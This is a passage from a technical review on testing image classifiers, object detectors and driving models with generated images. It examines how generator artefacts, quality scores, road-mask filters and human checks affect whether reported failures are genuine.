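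The newer versions spread the car's colour into the background or painted only part of the car in the requested colour. The planted error depended on all three properties being visible, so these images often did not trigger it. A tester who found the error with version 1.5 and repeated the test with version 2.1 might have seen it weaken or vanish, and wrongly concluded that version 1.5 had caused the error. Image quality mattered less, since the method still worked well when the team cut the denoising to five steps, which made the pictures visibly worse.

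The minivan images have similar problems. The descriptions specified a view from behind, but many of the images that VGG16 classified as snowplows show the side. Another description put people behind the minivan, but the images often had none. In a third case, Stable Diffusion rendered "lightning" as good lighting. A second generator that followed these descriptions more faithfully would produce different scenes, so the result would provide little evidence about the original failure.

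Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can report "false positive systematic errors". If most images for a description don't show the intended class, the classifier may be right to reject them, but the median will still indicate a failure. They see no reliable way to identify such cases without a source of correct answers, such as a human reviewer. They say that emphasising the object in the prompts was enough to prevent the problem in their own experiments.

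### How much two generators have in common

A second generator is useful to the extent that its faults differ from the first one's. Several studies have measured how distinctive generators are, but none tested whether the differences cause perception failures.

In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to four leading open generators (HiDream-O1-Dev, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512). A classifier trained to identify which generator made an image was right every time on new prompts. A simpler classifier that used only texture statistics was right 99.76% of the time. People asked which of two generators had made an image were right 62.61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

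These signatures go beyond the traces that autoencoders leave. Accuracy stayed above 99% when the team passed every image through the same autoencoder, and it was still 99.21% when they shrank the images to eight by eight pixels. The generators' images also differed in composition and background. Qwen-Image produced larger objects on average than the others, and HunyuanImage used a wider field of view. HiDream's backgrounds tended to include windows and brick, while Qwen-Image's were often dark and green.

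If generators' textures differ this much, a fault in one generator's texture is less likely to recur in another's, which helps a cross-generator check. But a new generator also changes the object's size and surroundings, and either change could remove a genuine failure. Object detectors find large objects more easily than small ones, so switching from HunyuanImage to Qwen-Image might remove a detector's failure even if both generators' images had the same faults.

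In *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) trained 40 classifiers to tell real images from generated ones, each on a set of images from one generator. The generators were mostly older models such as GANs. On ImageNet scenes, the classifiers recognised 91% of the images from the generator they had trained on, but only 14% of those from other generators. On faces, the figures were 99% and almost zero. So most, but not all, of the cues were specific to one generator. The classifiers that worked best on other generators' images had generally trained on generators whose images people found hard to tell from photographs. If this holds for newer generators, the most realistic ones may also share more traits.

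The kind of generator matters too. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) reports that when one real-or-generated classifier was tested on images from unfamiliar generators, its average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.87 for latent diffusion models, 0.73 for commercial generators, 0.41 for diffusion models that work directly on pixels, and 0.36 for GANs. A tester who found a failure with one latent diffusion model would therefore learn more from a GAN or a pixel-based model than from another latent diffusion model. By this standard, Stable Diffusion was a better second generator for Wiles and colleagues than DALL-E 2, because DALL-E 2 denoises pixels, as Imagen does.

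Training data can also make generators alike. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that diffusion models with different architectures, trained on the same pictures, produced nearly identical images when given the same starting noise and no further randomness. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) reports a similar result for small colour photographs. It also reports that images from several versions of Stable Diffusion resembled each other much more when the versions shared a seed. Repeating a test with the same seed on the next version of a generator is therefore a less independent check than it looks.

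### Running a cross-generator check

These results suggest a procedure:

1. **Fix the question first.** Write down the description, the error to count and the counting rule before running the second generator. Otherwise it is too easy to find some error that has increased.
2. **Choose a generator that differs in kind, maker and, if possible, training data.** Use new seeds.
3. **Measure a baseline for each generator.** Run the description with and without the condition, and compare the change within each generator rather than the failure rates between them.
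4. **Make enough images.** Suppose the second generator gives no bee errors for plain flies and Imagen's 0.72% for flies on flowers. The tester then needs about 1,100 images per prompt for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. The fence error, at 1.73%, needs about 460.
5. **Look at the images.** People who don't know the model's answers should check whether each image shows the right object and the condition. They can check all the failures and a random sample of the rest.

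The fourth step is easy for anyone who can run a generator, and Wiles and colleagues made millions of images with Imagen, but the fifth step takes more work.

Commercial generators make it hard to repeat a test with the same description. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) reports that GPT-Image-1.5, Ideogram v3 and Nano Banana all rewrite a prompt before using it, and only Ideogram returns the new text. If a tester asks for a pedestrian in fog and the generator adds a reflective jacket, the repeated test is easier than the original. Open generators avoid this problem because they use the prompt as written.

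Testing an object detector requires more controls than testing a classifier. The tester has to match the object's size and position across generators, for instance by comparing only pedestrians of similar height in pixels. The tester also has to check that the error is one a detector could make. An ImageNet classifier has to choose one label for a picture with both a crayfish and a net, so the label "chainlink fence" may mean only that it labeled the net instead of the crayfish. A detector can box both, so it might have no trouble with the same picture.

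### What it means if the failure persists or disappears

If a failure persists with a second generator, a fault peculiar to the first probably did not cause it. The two generators may still share a fault. For example, both may draw bees instead of flies, which would make the label wrong. Even a genuine failure may have a different cause from the one in the description. Many flies that visit flowers are hoverflies, which have stripes like a bee's or a wasp's. The classifier may be reacting to the stripes rather than the flower, and Wiles and colleagues did not test the two separately.

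A failure that disappears with a second generator is harder to interpret. The first generator may have been at fault, but the second may also have drawn an easier version of the scene, or a different scene altogether. That last problem can be common. *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026) tested five generators on 30 architectural prompts, with four images per prompt from each generator. In 42% of the sets, all four images misrepresented the prompt, and in 31% all four were right. Architectural details such as an Ionic capital are probably harder to draw than a car in snow. But a generator that gets a prompt wrong tends to get it wrong every time, so extra seeds often won't help.

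Before calling a failure spurious, a tester should confirm that the second generator produced enough images that show the condition at a similar size and in similar surroundings. If the model still doesn't fail on those images, the first generator probably caused the failure. The tester can strengthen this conclusion by finding the suspected fault in the first generator's images, removing it and running the model again.

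### Using generated images only to find candidates

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) avoid much of this difficulty in *DASH* by reporting failures only on real images. They looked for cases where a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, wrongly answers that an object is present.

Their program first adjusts the input of a diffusion model until the resulting image makes the vision-language model answer "yes" while an object detector, OWLv2, finds no such object. It then searches a web-scale image collection for real pictures that resemble the generated one, and keeps those that produce the same disagreement. Finally, it looks for more pictures similar to each of these to check whether the error recurs. If an artefact in the generated image caused the error, the search will usually find no real pictures that repeat it, and the tester loses only some computing time.

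For the model PaliGemma, this produced 3,895 groups of real images across 380 kinds of object. In one group, PaliGemma reported a leopard in pictures of beads. A search using written descriptions instead of generated images found 1,892 groups, so the generated images led to many failures that the descriptions missed.

The program relies on OWLv2 to decide whether the object is absent. To check these decisions, people looked at ten images for each of the 380 objects. The object was present in 5.2% of the images, and 7.8% were unclear, which leaves 87% as definite errors by the model being tested. The images show that a failure exists but not how common it is, because the program kept only images on which the model appeared to fail.

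The same approach could work for an object detector's false detections, with a different detector as the judge. But if both detectors made the same mistake, the program would discard a genuine failure. Missed objects would take more work, since someone has to confirm that the object is there and draw a box around it. Failures in rare conditions are the hardest to confirm this way. Augustin and colleagues note that even a collection of billions of images contains too few examples of some scenes to show a consistent error.

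## Translated driving images and an automatic check of the road

Matching photographs are even harder to find when the model under test drives a car. The model needs a new image many times a second, and each image depends on where its last command took the car. Engineers therefore often have a generator redraw frames from a simulator, to make them look like photographs or to change the season, weather or surroundings. Unlike a text prompt, a simulator frame shows exactly where the road and the cars should be. A program can score each redrawn image against the original frame and discard the bad ones, but this helps only if the score responds to the faults that cause the model's errors.

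### Thirteen quality scores and two models under test

In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) tested common image-quality scores. They used two GANs, pix2pix and CycleGAN, to make simulator images look like photographs. Pix2pix learned from photographs paired with maps that label each region as road, vehicle and so on, while CycleGAN learned from simulator images and photographs that didn't have to match.

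The team tested YOLOv3, an object detector, on 1,064 pairs of images from KITTI, a collection of street photographs, and Virtual KITTI, a computer-rendered copy of some of the same streets. To test DAVE-2, a lane-keeping model that converts a camera image into a steering angle, they matched 197 simulator frames by hand with photographs from a small indoor track. Because each translated image had a real counterpart, the team could measure how much a model's error on the translation differed from its error on a photograph of the same view.

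The researchers saved each GAN after about 10%, 50% and 90% of its training. YOLOv3's errors on generated images were statistically indistinguishable from its errors on photographs only when the images came from the most fully trained CycleGAN. For DAVE-2, this was true of three of the six saved versions.

The team then calculated 13 standard quality scores and checked whether worse scores went with larger errors. In the table, a positive correlation means they did. Each cell gives the range over the three training stages. PSNR compares pixels, SSIM compares local structure, and CPL compares the features an image classifier extracts. The team developed the scores in the last two rows.

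| Score | YOLOv3, CycleGAN | YOLOv3, pix2pix | DAVE-2, CycleGAN | DAVE-2, pix2pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | −0.08 to 0.09 | −0.35 to −0.30 | 0.33 to 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| SSIM | −0.06 to 0.03 | −0.26 to −0.18 | 0.28 to 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| CPL | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.16 to 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| TSS | −0.09 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| OC-TSS | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.42 |

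PSNR predicted DAVE-2's errors on CycleGAN images fairly well, but the object detector, YOLOv3, tended to do worse on pix2pix images with higher PSNR. A tester who discarded the pix2pix images with the lowest PSNR would therefore have tended to keep those on which YOLOv3 did badly.

The likely reason is that these scores treat every part of the image alike. A KITTI photograph has about 465,000 pixels, and a car 60 pixels wide and 40 high covers 0.5% of them. Erasing the car hardly changes PSNR, but changing the shade of the sky changes it a lot. This explains why the correlation would be weak, but not why it would be reversed. Differences between scenes might explain the reversal, since large parked cars leave less room for foliage, which is hard to reproduce pixel by pixel, and also make large detection errors more likely.

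Three of the 13 scores rate a whole set of images at once, so a tester can't use them to decide which images to discard. One of them, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), had a correlation of 0.24 with the detector's errors and 0.64 with DAVE-2's. If each correlation was calculated across the six sets of translated images, as the method suggests, any value below about 0.81 could easily be due to chance. Another, the Inception Score, is supposed to rise with quality, yet it correlated positively with errors on both tasks.

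### What changed when the score looked only at cars or road

Targeted Semantic Segmentation (TSS) and One Class TSS (OC-TSS) adapt the score to the driving task. Lambertenghi and Stocco trained a segmentation model on the classes that matter for each task, then measured how much its output on the translated image differed from the correct segmentation. TSS uses all of those classes, which for the detector were vehicle, road, environment and sky. OC-TSS uses only one class, which was vehicle for the detector and road for DAVE-2.

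Task-specific training alone made little difference, since TSS did about as well as the general scores. Restricting the score to one class, as OC-TSS does, helped much more. OC-TSS was the only score that correlated with prediction error in the right direction for both models and all six GAN versions. Its best correlation, 0.57, accounts for only about a third of the variation in YOLOv3's errors, and its worst, 0.15, accounts for 2%. OC-TSS is therefore better suited to comparing generators than to judging a single image.

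A segmentation model is also a vision model, so whatever hides a car from it may also hide the car from a detector. In this study, a poor OC-TSS score did point to a bad translation, because the scene was meant to stay the same. If the generator adds fog, the score can fall either because the car has disappeared from the picture or because the fog makes the car hard to see. Testers are looking for the second case, but a filter based on the score would remove both.

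General scores are still in use. *Cam2Sim* (2026), which rebuilds recorded drives in a simulator, uses PSNR, FID and two similar scores as evidence that its images are closer to the camera's. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) also reports such scores, but treats them only as a measure of how alike two images look. It also takes detectors trained on real images and runs them on the generated frames, to test whether they respond to both in the same way.

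### Three ways to redraw a simulated road

In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used OC-TSS as a filter and tested four lane-keeping models in the Udacity driving simulator. Three were convolutional networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch). The fourth was a vision transformer (ViT), which relates distant parts of an image to each other more directly than a convolutional network does. None of the four draws boxes around objects.

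The team changed the scenery in three ways:

- **Instruction editing.** InstructPix2Pix redraws the whole frame according to a command such as "change season to autumn". If the command has too much influence, the road can change shape, and if the original frame has too much, the season hardly changes.
- **Inpainting.** The simulator knows which pixels belong to the road. Stable Diffusion keeps those and paints everything else.
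- **Inpainting with refinement.** The team adds noise to the inpainted picture, and a second diffusion model with ControlNet removes it, following the edges of the original frame. This blends road and scenery, but it can also alter the road.

In this study, OC-TSS measures similarity instead of error. A segmentation model marks the road in the original and edited frames, and the score runs from 0 (completely different) to 1 (the same road). The filter rejects edited frames that score below 0.9, a threshold the team chose using 150 simulator images sorted into straight roads, left turns and right turns. In one example, an edited frame that kept the road scored 0.983, and one that changed a straight road into a left turn scored 0.732.

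The diffusion models took between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per image, too slow for a drive of 2,000 steps. So the team trained a CycleGAN to imitate each combination of editing strategy and condition, using 2,000 pairs of original and edited frames for each. A CycleGAN takes 12 milliseconds per image, which lengthened a test drive from 15.7 minutes to 16.0. During a drive, the CycleGAN redraws each frame, the driving model steers by the redrawn frame, and the simulator moves the car along the original road.

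This step adds another generator whose faults can appear in the images given to the model under test. The team kept the version of each CycleGAN with the best FID relative to the diffusion model's images, so a CycleGAN that copied the diffusion model's faults would have scored well.

### What the 3% figure counts

To check the filter, Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of original and edited images and asked whether both showed the same road. The filter had accepted half of the pairs and rejected the other half. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs.

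| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Filter rejected | 16 | 20 |

The paper's headline figure is that the filter wrongly accepted 3% of the image pairs (3 of 87). That total includes 36 pairs the filter rejected, which would never reach a driving model. Testers need the error rate among the accepted pairs, which is 3 of 51, or 6%. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. The same 3 pairs make up 13% of the 23 that people considered different.

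People disagreed with the filter far more often about rejected images, and judged 16 of the 36 (44%) to show the same road. Baresi and colleagues regard rejecting a good image as the less serious mistake, since the only loss is the time needed to make another. That would be true if the filter rejected good images at random. But if the segmentation model fails to detect the road in darkness or dust, the filter will discard the images that are hardest for a driving model.

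These figures exclude the 21 pairs without agreement. The filter had rejected 18 of them and accepted three. If all three accepted pairs were bad, the share of bad images among the accepted ones would be 6 of 54, or 11%.

The published table also combines the three strategies. In use, the filter rejected about 48% of the instruction-edited images, 12% of the refined ones and under 1% of the inpainted ones, but the survey used 18 accepted and 18 rejected pairs from each strategy. Inpainting keeps the road pixels unchanged, so many of its 18 rejections were probably false alarms, and the 44% may be too high for instruction editing. The 6% may be too low, because all three bad images that the filter accepted could have come from instruction editing, where they would make up at least a sixth of the accepted pairs.

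### The least realistic images exposed the most failures

In a second survey, people rated the realism of 18 images from each strategy that had passed the filter, on a scale from 1 to 5. Instruction editing got the lowest ratings of the three, and inpainting with refinement did slightly better than plain inpainting.

The driving tests covered every combination of four models, three strategies and nine conditions, for a total of 108 drives. The table shows how often the car left its lane.

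| Model under test | Instruction editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 89 | 9 | 4 |
| Chauffeur | 93 | 9 | 9 |
| Epoch | 135 | 38 | 20 |
| ViT | 42 | 31 | 40 |

The study found 600 failures, including collisions, and 411 of them came from instruction editing. A tester who ranked the strategies by failures exposed would choose instruction editing, which produced the least realistic images.

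Baresi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The images may have caused failures because they were unrealistic, even though they had passed the filter. Or they may have been further from the models' training data, making them a harder test of generalisation. Many of the failures would be spurious under the first explanation, but the second is compatible with real weaknesses in the models.

The team measured how far the edited images were from the training data by training a VAE on the driving models' training images and recording its reconstruction error on the edited ones. They used this error to sort conditions into familiar (sunny, summer and afternoon), intermediate (autumn, desert and winter) and unfamiliar (dust storm, forest and night). The next table shows the four models' total lane departures, with the average reconstruction error in brackets.

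| Conditions | Instruction editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 30 (0.074) | 11 (0.067) | 19 (0.070) |
| Unfamiliar | 224 (0.218) | 54 (0.078) | 40 (0.082) |

Distance explains part of the pattern. Instruction editing in familiar conditions had about the same reconstruction error as the other two strategies in unfamiliar conditions, and it caused fewer departures (30, compared with 54 and 40). If poor realism alone caused the failures, instruction editing should have caused more departures than the others. The 224 departures occurred where the reconstruction error was by far the highest.

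The top row supports the other explanation. Conditions there are the same for all three strategies and the distances differ little, yet instruction editing caused almost three times as many departures as inpainting. These departures are the most suspect because the simulator's default weather is sunny, so editing an image to show a sunny day shouldn't make the road harder to follow. If a car leaves its lane anyway, the generator is the likely cause, though summer foliage or a low afternoon sun could have made some difference.

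The reconstruction error can't distinguish unfamiliar scenes from artefacts, because both raise it. A VAE trained on clean simulator frames will poorly reconstruct both a night scene and a daytime scene covered in smears, so the 0.218 may partly measure poor realism.

Inpainting also leaves the road unchanged when it adds a dust storm around it, while instruction editing can make the road dusty too. A lane-keeping model depends mainly on the road, so inpainting may cause few failures because it leaves out dust on the road. If so, some of instruction editing's extra failures are genuine, and inpainting's low count understates how often the model would fail in a real dust storm.

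The ViT left the lane about equally often under all three strategies. This could be because artefacts in fine texture affect it less than they affect convolutional networks, or because it copes better than they do with unfamiliar scenery.

After Baresi and colleagues trained the models further on a mixture of original and edited images, failures in the simulator's own weather and lighting fell by 35.2% on average, and by up to 81.7% in fog. Training on the edited images therefore did more than help the models handle the generator's faults. This is some indirect evidence that the earlier failures were genuine, but it isn't proof, because training on varied images often improves a model even when the images are unrealistic.

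### How to separate the two explanations

The simulator can already render night without a generator, which makes a controlled test possible. An engineer would run the same model on the same track in four versions:

1. The unedited daytime track.
2. A daytime track redrawn as daytime, with a CycleGAN trained on the results of that edit.
3. Night as the simulator renders it.
4. Night made from the daytime frames by the generator.

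If the car leaves the lane in both redrawn versions but not in the simulator's night, the artefacts probably caused the failure. If it fails in both night versions but drives well in the redrawn daytime, darkness is the more likely cause. Failures in the redrawn night alone would be harder to explain, because the road may not be equally dark in the two nights. The engineer would have to match the road's brightness and contrast in the two nights before comparing the results.

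A second test could use single frames. The edit is supposed to leave the road unchanged, so the correct steering angle is known for every image. People would rate the realism of CycleGAN frames, and the engineer would compare the steering errors on frames that show the same stretch of road in the same condition but have different ratings. If the errors are larger on the less realistic frames, realism affects steering independently of the condition. Baresi and colleagues' ratings can't be used for this, because people rated the diffusion models' images and the cars apparently drove on CycleGAN images.

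Neither test replaces a real photograph, but one would be easy to take on the small indoor track from the earlier study, which is 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide and uses a car a sixteenth of normal size. An engineer could photograph the track with the lights on and again with them dimmed, have a generator darken the first set, and run DAVE-2 on both dark versions. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) compares a model's results on rendered scenes of a car's interior with results in the real world, and reports that most of the failures also occurred in the real world. Those scenes came from a conventional renderer, so the result provides little evidence about generator artefacts, but the method would work for them too.

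### What a road mask leaves out

OC-TSS compares the area that the road covers, so it misses any fault that leaves this area unchanged. Most importantly, it misses faults in lane markings, because Lambertenghi and Stocco's version counts painted lines as part of the road. A generator could erase the centre line or paint a second one, and the mask would still match. A lane-keeping model might then follow the wrong line, and the test would record a failure on an image that had passed the check.

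The filter also can't detect a strange texture on the asphalt or a shadow with nothing to cast it. A tester needs a detector of visible faults to catch those. The filter misses errors in the scenery too, and faint high-frequency signals of the kind CycleGAN can hide in its output. Because it scores each frame separately, it would miss trees changing shape from one frame to the next.

A check of the road would be almost irrelevant for an object detector, because the generator could remove every pedestrian and still score 1. Baresi and colleagues addressed this by also requiring a score of at least 0.9 for pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights when they tried their method on InterFuser, a driving model that uses three cameras and lidar, in the CARLA city simulator. InterFuser committed no infractions in ten scenarios without edited images, but ran 25 red lights and hit three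 vehicles with them.

Many of the failures involved red lights, and these results call for caution because a mask shows a traffic light's position but not its colour. A light that had faded from red to grey would score as well as the original. The team configured the inpainting to preserve the lights, but the CycleGAN that imitates it redraws the whole frame and may change them. Comparing the colour of each light before and after translation would show whether InterFuser had ignored a visible red signal.

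Checks that follow the lane lines fill one of these gaps. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025), which edits driving videos according to written instructions, measures how well the lanes a program detects in the video overlap with the known lanes. A diffusion model that makes the video look more realistic lowered this score slightly, from 52.11 to 50.96, and made the geometry a little less consistent between frames. Both measures are averages, so the lane could still have moved a long way in a few frames.

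### Combining scores with human judgement

Since no single score covers every fault, some newer validators combine several. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) presents HiL-TV, which feeds 13 comparison scores into a small classifier. Lambertenghi and Stocco had tested ten of these scores. The classifier learns from image pairs that people have labelled as valid or invalid. When it is uncertain about a new pair, a person labels the pair and the classifier learns from that label.

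HiL-TV sorted 97% of pairs correctly on average, on photographs of power-grid equipment and a public image collection. With the same amount of human labelling, it was clearly more accurate than two earlier single-score methods, including Riccio and Tonella's VAE-based approach. Neither collection came from a driving test, so a tester would have to label driving images and retrain the classifier.

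The labels also determine which conditions the filter keeps. One invalid example in the study is a picture of power lines in a snowstorm so heavy that even experts couldn't have found a fault in the equipment. Excluding such images makes sense for power line inspection, because you couldn't learn anything about the inspection model from its failure on them. But a car can drive into a whiteout, which may be a triggering condition under ISO 21448, so a driving team that used the same rule would discard a realistic test because it was hard.

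### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models can check content that a road mask ignores. *PQ-DAF* (2025) describes a filter for generated pictures of distracted drivers, which are used as training data. The model CogVLM rates how well each picture matches its prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. This is meant to catch a picture of a driver phoning when the prompt asked for texting. A picture that matches its prompt well can still contain artefacts.

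The result of an automatic check depends heavily on what the model is asked. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), two vision-language models judge whether a vehicle's camera could plausibly have recorded a generated road scene. Their instructions mention markings, kerbs, signs, lighting and shadows, and tell them to disregard compression artefacts and sensor noise. This stops them from rejecting an image for flaws that real dashcam footage also has, but it probably also makes them less likely to report unnatural fine texture, which can look much the same. They could therefore approve an image whose texture misleads a detector, even if they caught every impossible shadow.

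Xiang, Rastogi and Zhang (2025), in *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built a broader validator, ADGVE, for videos that Sora, Pika and Veo 3 made from text prompts. It combines an object detector, a segmentation model, a tracker and a rule-based check of whether vehicles keep to their lanes. It also uses a vision-language model to answer multiple-choice questions about image quality and traffic rules. The final score correlated only weakly with human quality ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.32, which fell to 0.20 without the vision-language model.

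The filter was nevertheless useful for training. When Xiang and colleagues trained the object detector DETR on KITTI photographs, its average precision was 42.0. Adding unfiltered videos lowered this to 39.4, while adding the same amount of filtered video raised it to 44.5. Some of the rejected videos must have harmed training.

The filter may not remove spurious failures from a test. A training filter can discard many good videos without much harm if enough remain, but a test result depends on the few videos on which the detector being tested fails, so losing those changes the result. ADGVE also uses features from its own object detector. If a pedestrian in fog confuses that detector, the video may get a low score because the scene is hard. Song and colleagues' survey of 91 studies lists trouble with rare data and specialised tasks among the common limits of generative models in driving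 tests, and testers need a validator most for rare scenes.

### Checking what the model relied on

An image can pass all these checks and still change how a model reaches its answer. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compares the parts of a photograph that a model relies on with the parts it relies on in the generated counterpart. For each image, a program searches for a small change that would shift the model's output by a set amount, and records where the change falls. If it falls on the lane lines in the photograph but on the sky in the generated image, the model has used different evidence, even if its answer is the same.

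They tested a steering model and two segmentation models, one for drivable road and one for lane lines, on 96 KITTI scenes redrawn by ten generators. Agreement between a model's outputs on the original and redrawn images was at most weakly correlated with agreement in the evidence behind those outputs (rank correlations between −0.14 and 0.22). In 14.8% of the evaluations, the image looked faithful and the output agreed relatively well, but the evidence had shifted. That is slightly more than the 13.5% expected if the two kinds of agreement were unrelated.

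One of the ten generators produced visibly broken images, with an average SSIM of 0.25, compared with 0.59 for the basic version. Yet the drivable-road model's output on these images matched its output on the photographs more closely than with any other generator's images (0.58, compared with 0.38 for the basic version). A tester who chose a generator by that agreement would have picked one that Safaei and colleagues classify as a failure.

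To check that their method detects a real shift, Safaei and colleagues trained one copy of the steering model to rely on a small patch in the corner of the image and another to rely on the road. Both copies agreed equally well with the original model. For the first copy, the method found 3.5 times as much evidence in the patch as chance would predict, and for the second it found less than chance would predict. The method is still too unstable to judge individual images. When the team located the evidence with a second technique, the two techniques agreed well for drivable road (0.87) but barely for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). They recommend using the method to choose suspicious scenes for people to inspect.

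## Inpainted obstacles sorted by hand

Some faults are obvious, so several teams that inpaint objects into photographs have people discard the bad pictures. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues did so in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, presented at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2026. Four of the five object detectors they tested are open-vocabulary, which means they look for whatever a text prompt describes. The fifth, Faster R-CNN, has the usual fixed list of classes.

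### Two ways to put an object on the road

The team started with LostAndFound, a collection of street photographs with small obstacles such as toys on the road. They kept the 179 test photographs with exactly one labelled obstacle of at least 3,000 pixels. A program then chose up to four nouns at random from WordNet, a dictionary database, and prompted an inpainting version of Stable Diffusion to replace the obstacle with a "hybrid" of them. Twenty attempts per photograph gave 3,580 images.

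In the second procedure, the model painted one recognisable thing at a time over objects on the road in NuImages, a set of photographs taken from cars. ChatGPT supplied the list of things to paint, all unusual in a street and mostly animals and household items.

Many early results had unnaturally sharp edges. For the hybrids, the team masked an oval instead of the whole rectangular box. They also gave the model only a 512-pixel square around the obstacle, which produced better blending than giving it the full photograph. For NuImages, they matched the size of the square to the object and added 32 pixels of padding around the mask, which reduced artefacts at the boundary.

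They then sorted the images by hand and removed the hybrids in which the model had painted no object, had only slightly altered the background, or had erased the original obstacle. This left 3,539 hybrids, 41 fewer than before. The sorted NuImages set has 4,102 images.

The manual sort removed only 1.1% of the images, but it could hardly have been stricter with hybrids. Nobody knows what a hybrid of four random nouns should look like, so a reviewer can tell when the object is missing but not when it is badly drawn. An error in a familiar animal, such as a third leg on a penguin, would be easier to spot.

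### Loose boxes and missed objects

The table shows results for the real obstacles and the hybrids, using the prompt that worked best for each detector on the real photographs. An object counts as missed if no box with a confidence above 0.1 has an IoU above 0.5 with the label.

| Detector | Prompt | Missed, real | Missed, inpainted | False boxes per real image | False boxes per inpainted image |
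|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | object | 14% | 16% | 10.5 | 9.7 |
| OmDet-Turbo | object | 15% | 25% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| MDETR | object, animal, person | 11% | 37% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| YOLO-World | object on the street | 26% | 49% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | none | 79% | 38% | 3.8 | 11.4 |

Many of the "false" boxes probably surround real things, because only the obstacle has a label.

Grounding DINO missed similar shares of the real obstacles (25 of 179) and the hybrids (582 of 3,539), but its average precision (AP) fell from 55 on the real obstacles to 20 on the hybrids. Mütze and colleagues found this drop surprising, since the hybrids are clearly visible, and suggested that the hybrids don't look realistic enough.

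Inaccurate labels could also explain the failures. The test reuses the old obstacle's box, but the image generator may not fill it. If the new object is 80% as wide and 80% as high as the box, even a perfect detection has an IoU of only 0.64. AP averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and that detection would pass three of them and fail seven. At 70% of the width and height, the IoU is 0.49 and the test records a miss. This is the opposite of over-generation, where the object extends beyond its box.

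The published scores support this explanation. With the threshold at 0.5, Grounding DINO's precision-recall score was 65 for real obstacles and 66 for hybrids, so the drop in AP must come almost entirely from the stricter thresholds. When the team lowered the threshold to 0.1, the score rose to 81 for hybrids but only 68 for real obstacles, so in many images the detector had drawn a box in roughly the right place that overlapped the label by less than half. Poor realism could still play a part, because smeared outlines might also lead a detector to draw its box badly, but it doesn't seem to have made the hybrids harder for Grounding DINO to find.

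Much of the same team had the label problem again when they trained detectors to find unfamiliar objects on roads. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on inpainted objects with the old boxes and another with new boxes that Grounding DINO had drawn around whatever the inpainting model had painted. On real photographs of road obstacles, the first detector scored an AP of 1.3 and the second scored 46.9. Part of the gap may come from old boxes around patches where the model had painted nothing, but the old boxes were clearly poor labels for the new objects.

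Some of Grounding DINO's 582 misses are therefore probably good detections of objects smaller than their labels. The miss rate also depended heavily on the prompt, rising to 54% on the same hybrids when the team used "something on the street" instead of "object". The pictures hadn't changed, so artefacts alone can't explain the increase.

### Generated objects that are too easy to find

Faster R-CNN missed 79% of the real obstacles but only 38% of the inpainted ones. A tester who had only the inpainted images would have underestimated the detector's miss rate by about half.

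One possible reason is that Faster R-CNN can report only the 80 COCO classes, and many real road obstacles belong to none of them. An inpainted hybrid of random nouns might look more like an animal or a piece of furniture that COCO includes. But Faster R-CNN also drew three times as many false boxes on the inpainted images, although the streets were the same. Something about the inpainted patches apparently triggered these boxes, so some of its correct detections may be luck.

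In an appendix, Mütze and colleagues tested what triggers a detection in Grounding DINO. They put different things where the obstacle had been and gave the model the prompt "object on the street". The table also includes their results for real obstacles and hybrids with the same prompt.

| In the obstacle's place | Found |
|---|---|
| Real obstacle | 162 of 179 (91%) |
| Plain white oval | 175 of 179 (98%) |
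| Plain grey oval | 162 of 179 (91%) |
| Inpainted hybrid | 2,605 of 3,539 (74%) |
| Patch of road copied from elsewhere in the scene | 1 of 16 |
| Failed inpainting with no object | 0 of 21 |

The copied patches also have hard edges, but Grounding DINO detected only one of them. So a sharp edge alone rarely triggers a detection, and contrast with the road seems to matter more. The failed inpaintings show that generated pixels alone rarely trigger a detection either, though with only 21 images the true detection rate could be as high as 13%.

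The team concludes that inpainting is a reasonable way to challenge these detectors, because Grounding DINO responds to objects and not merely to generated content. That seems right for false detections. The ovals are more worrying for tests that count misses, because Grounding DINO found a featureless white shape more often than a real obstacle, although the ovals fit their labels and many hybrids didn't. If the inpainting model paints a bright smear instead of a penguin, the detector will probably box the smear and the test will record a success.

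Such smears may be common, because the team noticed that inpainted content often looked brighter than its surroundings. When they replaced the brightest pixels with the average colour of the area around them, Grounding DINO's confidence mostly stayed about the same or rose, but they looked only at particular examples and gave no totals.

### Scenes where almost everything goes unseen

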